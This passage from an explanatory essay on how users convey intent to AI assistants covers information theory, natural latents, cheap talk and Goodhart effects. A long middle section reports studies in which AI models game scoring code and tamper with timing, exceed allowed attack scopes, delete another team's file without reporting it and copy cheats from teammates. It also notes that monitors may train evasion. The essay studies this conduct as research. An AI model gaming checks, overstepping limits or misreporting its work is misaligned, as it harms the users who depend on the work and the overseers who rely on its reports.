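The third row has the same critical rate as the case of 781 and 289 classes. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 781 classes, so a code that needed ten saved nothing by relying on what the receiver already knew. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but they show that the minimum can be a poor estimate of what a practical code needs.

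The most realistic test was RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot decides which rocks are worth collecting. The sender had 40 classes and the receiver 7, which gives a critical rate of 2.5 bits that Nixon rounds up to 3. Distortion stayed above 0.73 at lower rates and fell only to 0.52 at higher ones. In this test, giving the receiver slightly more memory helped much more than sending extra bits. Distortion fell to 0.17 when the receiver had two memory states instead of one, and to 0.11 when it had three.

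#### What follows for people and AI

The lower limit is the best-supported part of the theory. Nixon proves it for two agents that see the same history, provided that the receiver sometimes faces a situation it can't resolve. According to the theorem, the resulting distortion is at least a fixed amount, but the proof sketch shows only that a confusion happens with some positive probability. If it happens once in a thousand steps, the average distortion could be much smaller than that amount. The other half of the claimed transition, that errors shrink exponentially above the critical rate, has been proved only for a special case where the steps are independent of each other and the receiver's actions don't affect what the sender sees.

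Nixon presents the consequences for human oversight and for training AI on human feedback as qualitative. A count of memory states is a crude description of a person or a language model.

The direction of the message matters even more for conveying intent. In the part of the paper about alignment, the AI is the sender and the human is the receiver, so the critical rate limits how well an AI can explain its finer distinctions to a person, not how well the person can instruct the AI. That limit is relevant to someone reading an assistant's report on why it kept some files. Yet the paper compares the rate with the one bit that a person sends to the AI by choosing between two answers.

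If we reverse the roles in the same model, a human sender would need zero bits to convey their coarse class, because an agent with finer classes always knows which coarse class it is in. This result follows from the assumptions that both agents see the same history and that the sender's intent depends on nothing else. But a user's wish to keep the drafts may not depend on anything the assistant has seen. Nayebi's bounds on reaching agreement allow the two sides to start with different information, though they don't cover where an agent's distinctions come from.

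### Pointing to a concept in someone else's model

One of Nixon's two agents has classes that subdivide the other's. Real concepts may overlap without nesting like this, or one side may have a concept with no equivalent on the other. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described this difficulty in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*.

Wentworth observes that people's wants are mostly about things they don't observe directly. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "keep everything on projects that are still open." Nobody directly observes whether a project is open. The user infers it from invoices, emails and meetings, so in statistical terms it is a latent variable in the user's model of the world. The assistant's model has its own latent variables, possibly learned from very different data. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the assistant's model, or in the world, correspond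 to the ones the user cares about.

Replacing the latent variable with what the user can see doesn't solve the problem. The user wants the only copy of a contract to survive even if they would never notice its loss, and an assistant that aimed only to make the folder look right could erase it. Sensing has the same weakness if the user's signal covers only what they can see.

A user's request may also refer to something that doesn't exist. Suppose a user believes that everyone edits the same file for each report, and asks the assistant to keep the master copies. If three departments have been editing separate copies for years, no file is the master copy in the user's sense. The assistant can choose the newest or the longest file, but neither is what the user meant. The earlier example, in which a short question pointed to a person's judgment in about 90 bits, relied on the model already containing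 something that matched that judgment.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have since looked for conditions under which a counterpart must exist. Their main results appear in *Natural Latents* (2025). Two agents make the same predictions about what they can observe, but may explain those observations with different latent variables. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions with respect to separate parts of the observations:

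- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, one part gives no further information about the other. The variable accounts for everything the parts have in common.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough by itself to determine the variable.

Let C be the user's concept of whether a project has closed, and let L be some variable in the assistant's model. Suppose the project's invoices and its emails are each enough to determine C, so C is redundant. If L also mediates between the invoices and the emails, then C must be a function of L, meaning that anyone who knows L can work out C.

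When L is fixed, the invoices and emails are independent of each other. But C can be worked out from either one alone, and anything that can be worked out from each of two independent sources must be constant. So C has a single value for each value of L.

If the user's concept and the assistant's variable each satisfy both conditions, each is a function of the other, so they are the same concept under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions about the agents, the natural latent conditions are the most general ones that guarantee a translation.

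A guarantee that C can be worked out from L does not ensure that the assistant has an internal variable corresponding to C. The complete set of invoices is a variable that mediates between the invoices and the emails, because once the invoices are known, they provide no further information about the emails. An assistant that memorised the invoices would therefore meet the condition. It would have the information needed to tell whether a project has closed, but it might have no internal variable that corresponds to closing.

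#### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real documents contain mistakes, so neither condition will hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for this, with an error in the translation that is limited by the errors in the conditions. A simple version in terms of entropy is

H(C|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(C|X₁) + H(C|X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about the user's concept C that remains once the assistant's variable L is known. The first term on the right is the information the invoices and emails still share once L is known. The other two terms are the uncertainty about C that remains after reading only the invoices or only the emails.

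Suppose half of all projects have closed, and each project has one invoice and one email, each of which gives the wrong status 5% of the time. Each of the last two terms is then 0.29 bits. Even if L mediates perfectly, the limit is 0.57 bits out of a possible 1, which is too weak to rely on. L can actually leave some of this uncertainty. If it is just a copy of the status on the invoice, it mediates perfectly but leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. With five invoices and five emails per project, all with independent errors, the limit falls below 0.03 bits, and someone who knows L can tell whether a project has closed at least 98% of the time. It is therefore safest to assume that a concept is shared when it leaves many separate traces.

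These are averages, so they give little protection in rare cases. Suppose one project in a thousand is under a legal order to preserve its files. Whether a given project is under such an order has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits. An assistant whose model ignored such orders would still be within a limit of 0.03 bits, yet it would erase files the company has to keep.

The user's own decisions may also leave no trace in the data. The assistant can't infer from the invoices or the emails whether the user wants the drafts kept, so the theorem doesn't imply that the assistant has a variable for that preference. At best, natural latents ensure that the user and the assistant can share the concept of a draft. The user still has to send the bit that specifies whether to keep the drafts.

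Even when a translation exists, somebody has to find it. If L has sixteen possible values, there are 2¹⁶ ways to sort them into "closed" and "open", so the user may need to supply up to 16 bits, for example by labelling one project for each value. This is manageable for one concept if the user knows the right labels, but harder for a concept such as "might matter in a lawsuit", where the user can't tell which examples fit.

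## When the meaning is understood and the conduct does not follow

Suppose the user has told the assistant to archive the old reports and leave the drafts alone, and the assistant knows which projects have closed. It can correctly say what the user wants, but it erases the whole folder because its developers trained it to maximise free disk space. In Weaver's terms, the message succeeds at the semantic level but fails at the effectiveness level.

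Most of the evidence for this kind of failure comes from reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or breaking the rules instead of doing the task.

### Models that can say what the user wanted

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model, on programming and AI research tasks. METR is a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the scoring software for the correct answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

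After o3 produced a plan of this kind, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so some of its failures may have been misunderstandings.

o3 got the question after it had made its plan, so its ten answers show only that it could recognise the conflict when asked. It may not have considered the user's intention while planning. In a second experiment, which deals with this better, METR added one of four instructions to the prompt for another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14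 of 20 runs. A lack of information about the user's wishes can't easily explain these results, because the prompt stated them.

Hacking was rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another, where the model could see the whole scoring function.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and agents did not take them in 42.9% of runs. For six of the seven agents, a judge model found signs that the agent knew what it was doing in at least 88% of the runs in which it took a shortcut. But an agent can know that something is a shortcut without knowing that the user would object. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of the runs in which it took one, and questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the validity of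 the shortcut in 34.7% of its own such runs.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives two reasons to think that models' hacks in games are deliberate. A model that hacks once almost always does it again, and some models acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. The first reason is weaker, because a model that had misunderstood a rule would also keep breaking it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on which systems they could attack. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to go beyond the limits at least some of the time. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

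When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks misunderstanding may explain some of the other answers. A model that says its action was allowed may have misread the rules or misreported what it knew, and its answer doesn't show which. In a few cases the written reasoning is clearer, because it shows the model considering whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead.

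### How often agents cheat

If models cheat because the rules are unclear, stating the rules clearly should stop them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs. The first prompt didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The third also listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

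Cheating fell from 33.0% with the first prompt to 8.5% with the strictest. Some of that fall probably came from telling models something they hadn't assumed. But the threat of failure also gave them a reason to comply, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to information. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when warned. The methods also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

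Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

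| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates measure conduct, so by themselves they don't show whether the agent with the shared cache understood that the other team would mind. Still, the rates for three models from one developer range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the models' ability to read instructions seems unlikely to differ that much. In its own tests, AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training have a large influence on cheating.

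### Unequal information and different aims

One could respond that these results are still about information, because the user can't see what the agent is doing. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that value alignment is mainly a problem of unequal information, and that robust alignment is therefore impossible without language.

The argument starts from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a job to another (the agent):

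1. If the two have different aims but the same information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent act exactly as the principal would. Different aims are therefore not enough to cause a problem.
2. If they have the same aims but can't share what they know, the agent can still do the wrong thing. In LaCroix's example, the principal chooses a number, the agent has to guess it, and both get paid only if the guess is right. Different aims are therefore not necessary either.
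3. The underlying problem must then be unequal information. Solving it in complex cases takes a way to transfer complex information, and language is uniquely good at this because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

The second step is sound, and it describes the file assistant that would do what the user wants if it had three more bits of information. The first step relies on more than information, because a contract controls an agent only if the principal can reward or punish it. Suppose the assistant's only aim is to free disk space. The user knows this and can watch every file disappear, but can't stop it. Neither side lacks information, yet the user still loses the reports. LaCroix acknowledges in a footnote that the result about contracts comes from an idealised model.

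Whether unequal information does harm also depends on whether the parties' aims differ. LaCroix's earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), gives the example of a mechanic who tells a car's owner that several parts need replacing. The owner can't check this, but that would hardly matter if the mechanic didn't profit from unnecessary work. LaCroix calls unequal information both necessary and sufficient for such problems. This fits poorly with LaCroix's definition of the value alignment problem, under which the problem can arise from misaligned objectives or from unequal information.

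It also matters who has the private information. In the number game the principal has it, as a user does when giving an instruction, but in the mechanic's case the agent has it. Economists usually study the second kind, where the agent hides what it knows or has done. Better language helps a user explain what to archive, but it helps much less in finding out what the assistant did if the assistant's reports are unreliable, as AISI found them to be about cheating.

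LaCroix claims that language is necessary for alignment, not that it is sufficient, so METR's results don't refute the claim. LaCroix also doubts that language models understand anything and describes their output as "literally meaningless", but accepts that a functional grasp of language might be enough to fix some failures of information. o3 had such a grasp, since it could correctly say that its plan went against the user's intention. Its conduct is therefore evidence against treating alignment as mainly a problem of information, at least of information passing from user to system.

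### What a sender with other aims can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information can pass between parties with different aims through "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't check. In their model, the sender knows the facts and the receiver makes the decision.

Suppose the assistant knows what share of a folder is safe to clear. Any share from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first. The user wants to clear exactly that share, but the assistant aims to have the user clear 10 percentage points more. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the share cleared and their ideal share.

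If the user believed exact figures, the assistant would say 60% when the truth was 50%. A user who expected this would subtract 10 points, so the assistant would say 70%, and so on. Exact figures therefore can't be credible. But two broad messages can be:

- "Less than 30% is safe." The user clears 15%, the middle of that range.
- "More than 30% is safe." The user clears 65%.

When the truth is exactly 30%, the assistant's ideal is 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. Below 30% it does better with the first message, and above 30% with the second. No honest system with three or more ranges is stable when the aims are this far apart. As they diverge further, the messages become coarser:

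| Difference in aims, in percentage points | Most ranges that can be credible | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 |

At 25 points the user learns nothing from the assistant, however good the connection between them.

Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, apply this result to AI agents that would manage a mobile phone network. One agent might aim to save energy while another balances traffic, and they send each other reports. If Δ is the difference in aims as a fraction of the whole range, the number of credible ranges is at most

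N(Δ) = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 √(1 + 2/Δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Chergui and colleagues conclude that shared aims, rather than bandwidth, limit what such agents can tell each other. That follows for one-off messages between perfectly rational agents, but a receiver that can check reports against its own measurements may learn much more. They also list adapting the limit to language models, which aren't perfectly rational, as an open problem.

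In their network, one AI agent sends the message to another. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies messages from an AI to a human. It replaces cheap talk with Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. The human has to guess a string of yes/no facts and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI's goal is for the human to guess "yes" as often as possible.

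In an example with 100 files, 30 are safe to erase, and "yes" means erase. Without advice, the user keeps every file and is right about 70. The AI's best rule is to recommend erasing all 30 safe files and 30 of the other 70. Half of the recommended files are safe, so a user who minds both kinds of mistake equally has no reason to refuse. A user who follows the advice is right about 30 of the 60 recommended files and all 40 of the others, for a total of 70, the same as without advice.

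The recommendations carry 0.28 bits per file but are worth nothing to this user, who still makes 30 mistakes. The user used to make all 30 by keeping files that were safe to erase, and now makes all 30 by erasing files that were needed. A user who minded losing needed files more would demand stronger evidence before erasing anything.

When the facts are independent, as in this example, Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI's best rule never makes the human more accurate on average. When the facts are related, the human can gain, but advice under such a rule removes at most half of the mistakes the human would have made alone. Yachbes and Tardos express this limit as a ratio of 3/2 between the human's scores with and without advice. The ratio is a maximum, although the word "guarantees" in the paper's title might suggest a minimum. The human never does worse with advice than without it, but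 only because the model assumes that the human reasons perfectly and knows the AI's rule.

Cheap talk can also damage communication in the other direction, when a user instructs an AI. Suppose an assistant always clears 10 percentage points more than it thinks the user wants. A user who wants 30% cleared may learn to ask for 20%, and the assistant may learn to add the difference back. This would be a semantic failure, because the assistant would no longer learn the exact figure the user wants. In METR's experiment, by contrast, o3 understood the user's intention and could repeat it, but it still hacked in most runs.

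### Good averages and strong optimisation

A small gap in an instruction can also do great harm when the assistant has its own aim. Suppose a prompt answers nineteen yes/no questions, each equally likely to go either way beforehand, but leaves out whether to erase or archive the user's files. From past experience, 98% of users want their files archived. The missing answer therefore carries only 0.14 bits, and the prompt conveys more than 99% of the information in the request.

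With the losses used earlier, 100 for wrongly erasing and 2 for wrongly archiving, an assistant that acts on the probabilities archives the files and loses 0.04 on average. An assistant trained to maximise free disk space erases them and loses 98 on average. Both have the same prompt and knowledge of users. The number of missing bits doesn't show what an assistant with another aim will do.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy version of the user's intent, and argues that an agent that optimises the prompt will exploit whatever was lost. It cites a theorem that any proxy for a true reward can be hacked unless one of the two is constant. A proxy can be hacked if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. The theorem needs an exception for proxies that rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does. It also doesn't establish how far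 the true reward would fall, or whether an agent would find such a change.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which the loss has no limit. In their model, the user wants more of every attribute of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps improving its score for as long as it can. They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

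Suppose a disk holds 100 GB, and the user values both free space, x, and room for old records, y, with a total value of ln x + ln y. The assistant's goal mentions only free space:

| Free space (GB) | Records (GB) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The assistant's score rises in every row. The user gains at first, is back at the starting point by 90 GB, and then loses without limit as the records approach zero.

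The result isn't always this bad. The user's loss is unlimited only if no amount of the listed attributes could make up for reducing the omitted ones to their minimum. If the goal omits only the drafts, which are worth 1 unit, the user can lose at most 1 unit. And if keeping the records took up no space, the assistant would gain nothing by erasing them.

#### Why a small KL divergence may not help

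Developers often try to limit this problem by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour. When they train a language model on human feedback, they usually reward it for a high score and penalise it for KL divergence from its earlier behaviour. The score comes from a learned reward model, so it contains errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on how often very large errors occur.

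Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls off more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates one of the old model's outputs by more than t points is 1/t², for large t. The chance that an output is overrated by more than a million points is then one in a trillion. Suppose a new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the old one. Its average score rises by at least 1,000 points, but its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.03 bits. A policy that produces outputs even rarer under the old model can get a higher score with a smaller divergence.

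If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, outputs that rare would be overrated by only about 28 points, and the same policy would gain 0.03 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty in training can raise the true value arbitrarily high. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than the old model.

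The new policy in the example acts like the old one 99.9% of the time, so "no more useful" isn't a catastrophe unless the rare outputs do great harm. Suppose the old assistant destroys the only copy of something in one job in a million, and the new one does so in one job in a thousand. The KL divergence between them can be as low as 0.009 bits, but if each loss does 100,000 units of harm, the average harm per job rises from 0.1 to 100 units.

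Kwa and colleagues also examined existing reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed. Their result is therefore a warning about future sources of reward, not an explanation of the cheating that METR and others observed.

### Limiting, doubting and correcting

All of these losses depend on how hard the system optimises. In the disk example, an assistant that stopped at 50 GB would have helped the user. But knowing where to stop takes information about the records, which the goal left out.

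Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a limit that doesn't need this information. The agent takes the actions that a trusted policy might choose, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top tenth, weighted by how likely the trusted policy was to choose them. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy would destroy the only copy of something in one job in a million, the agent would do so in at most one in 100,000. A KL penalty doesn't give this protection because it limits the average change, not the change for each action. However, the agent can't do much better than the trusted policy if good actions are very rare, and the trusted policy has to be fairly safe already.

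Another approach is to make the system uncertain about its goal. An assistant that treats its instructions as evidence of what the user wants, as in inverse reward design, would notice that the long prompt doesn't mention erasing and would archive the files or ask. This approach handles omitted attributes well, provided the assistant aims to satisfy the user. It doesn't help with o3's behaviour in METR's test, because o3 wasn't in doubt about whether its plan matched the user's intention.

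The user can also keep correcting the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can prevent the loss if the revisions are frequent enough that the agent can't go far wrong between them. A user who sees the records shrinking can add them to the goal at 60 GB. But the user has to notice the problem first, and correction comes too late for a deleted file that has no other copy.

METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may train it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests that developers use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fix those flaws.

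When several agents work together, a correction may not reach all of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Some may have read this as permission to cheat.

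Permission is a less likely explanation for what followed. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, but so did 34% of those that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer. These agents could tell from the rejection that the cheat was unwanted, but they could also learn from the record how to do it. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

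A company could protect itself without changing the file assistant's aims by keeping every erased file for thirty days in a separate system that the assistant cannot access. If the assistant erased the wrong reports, the user could then restore them.
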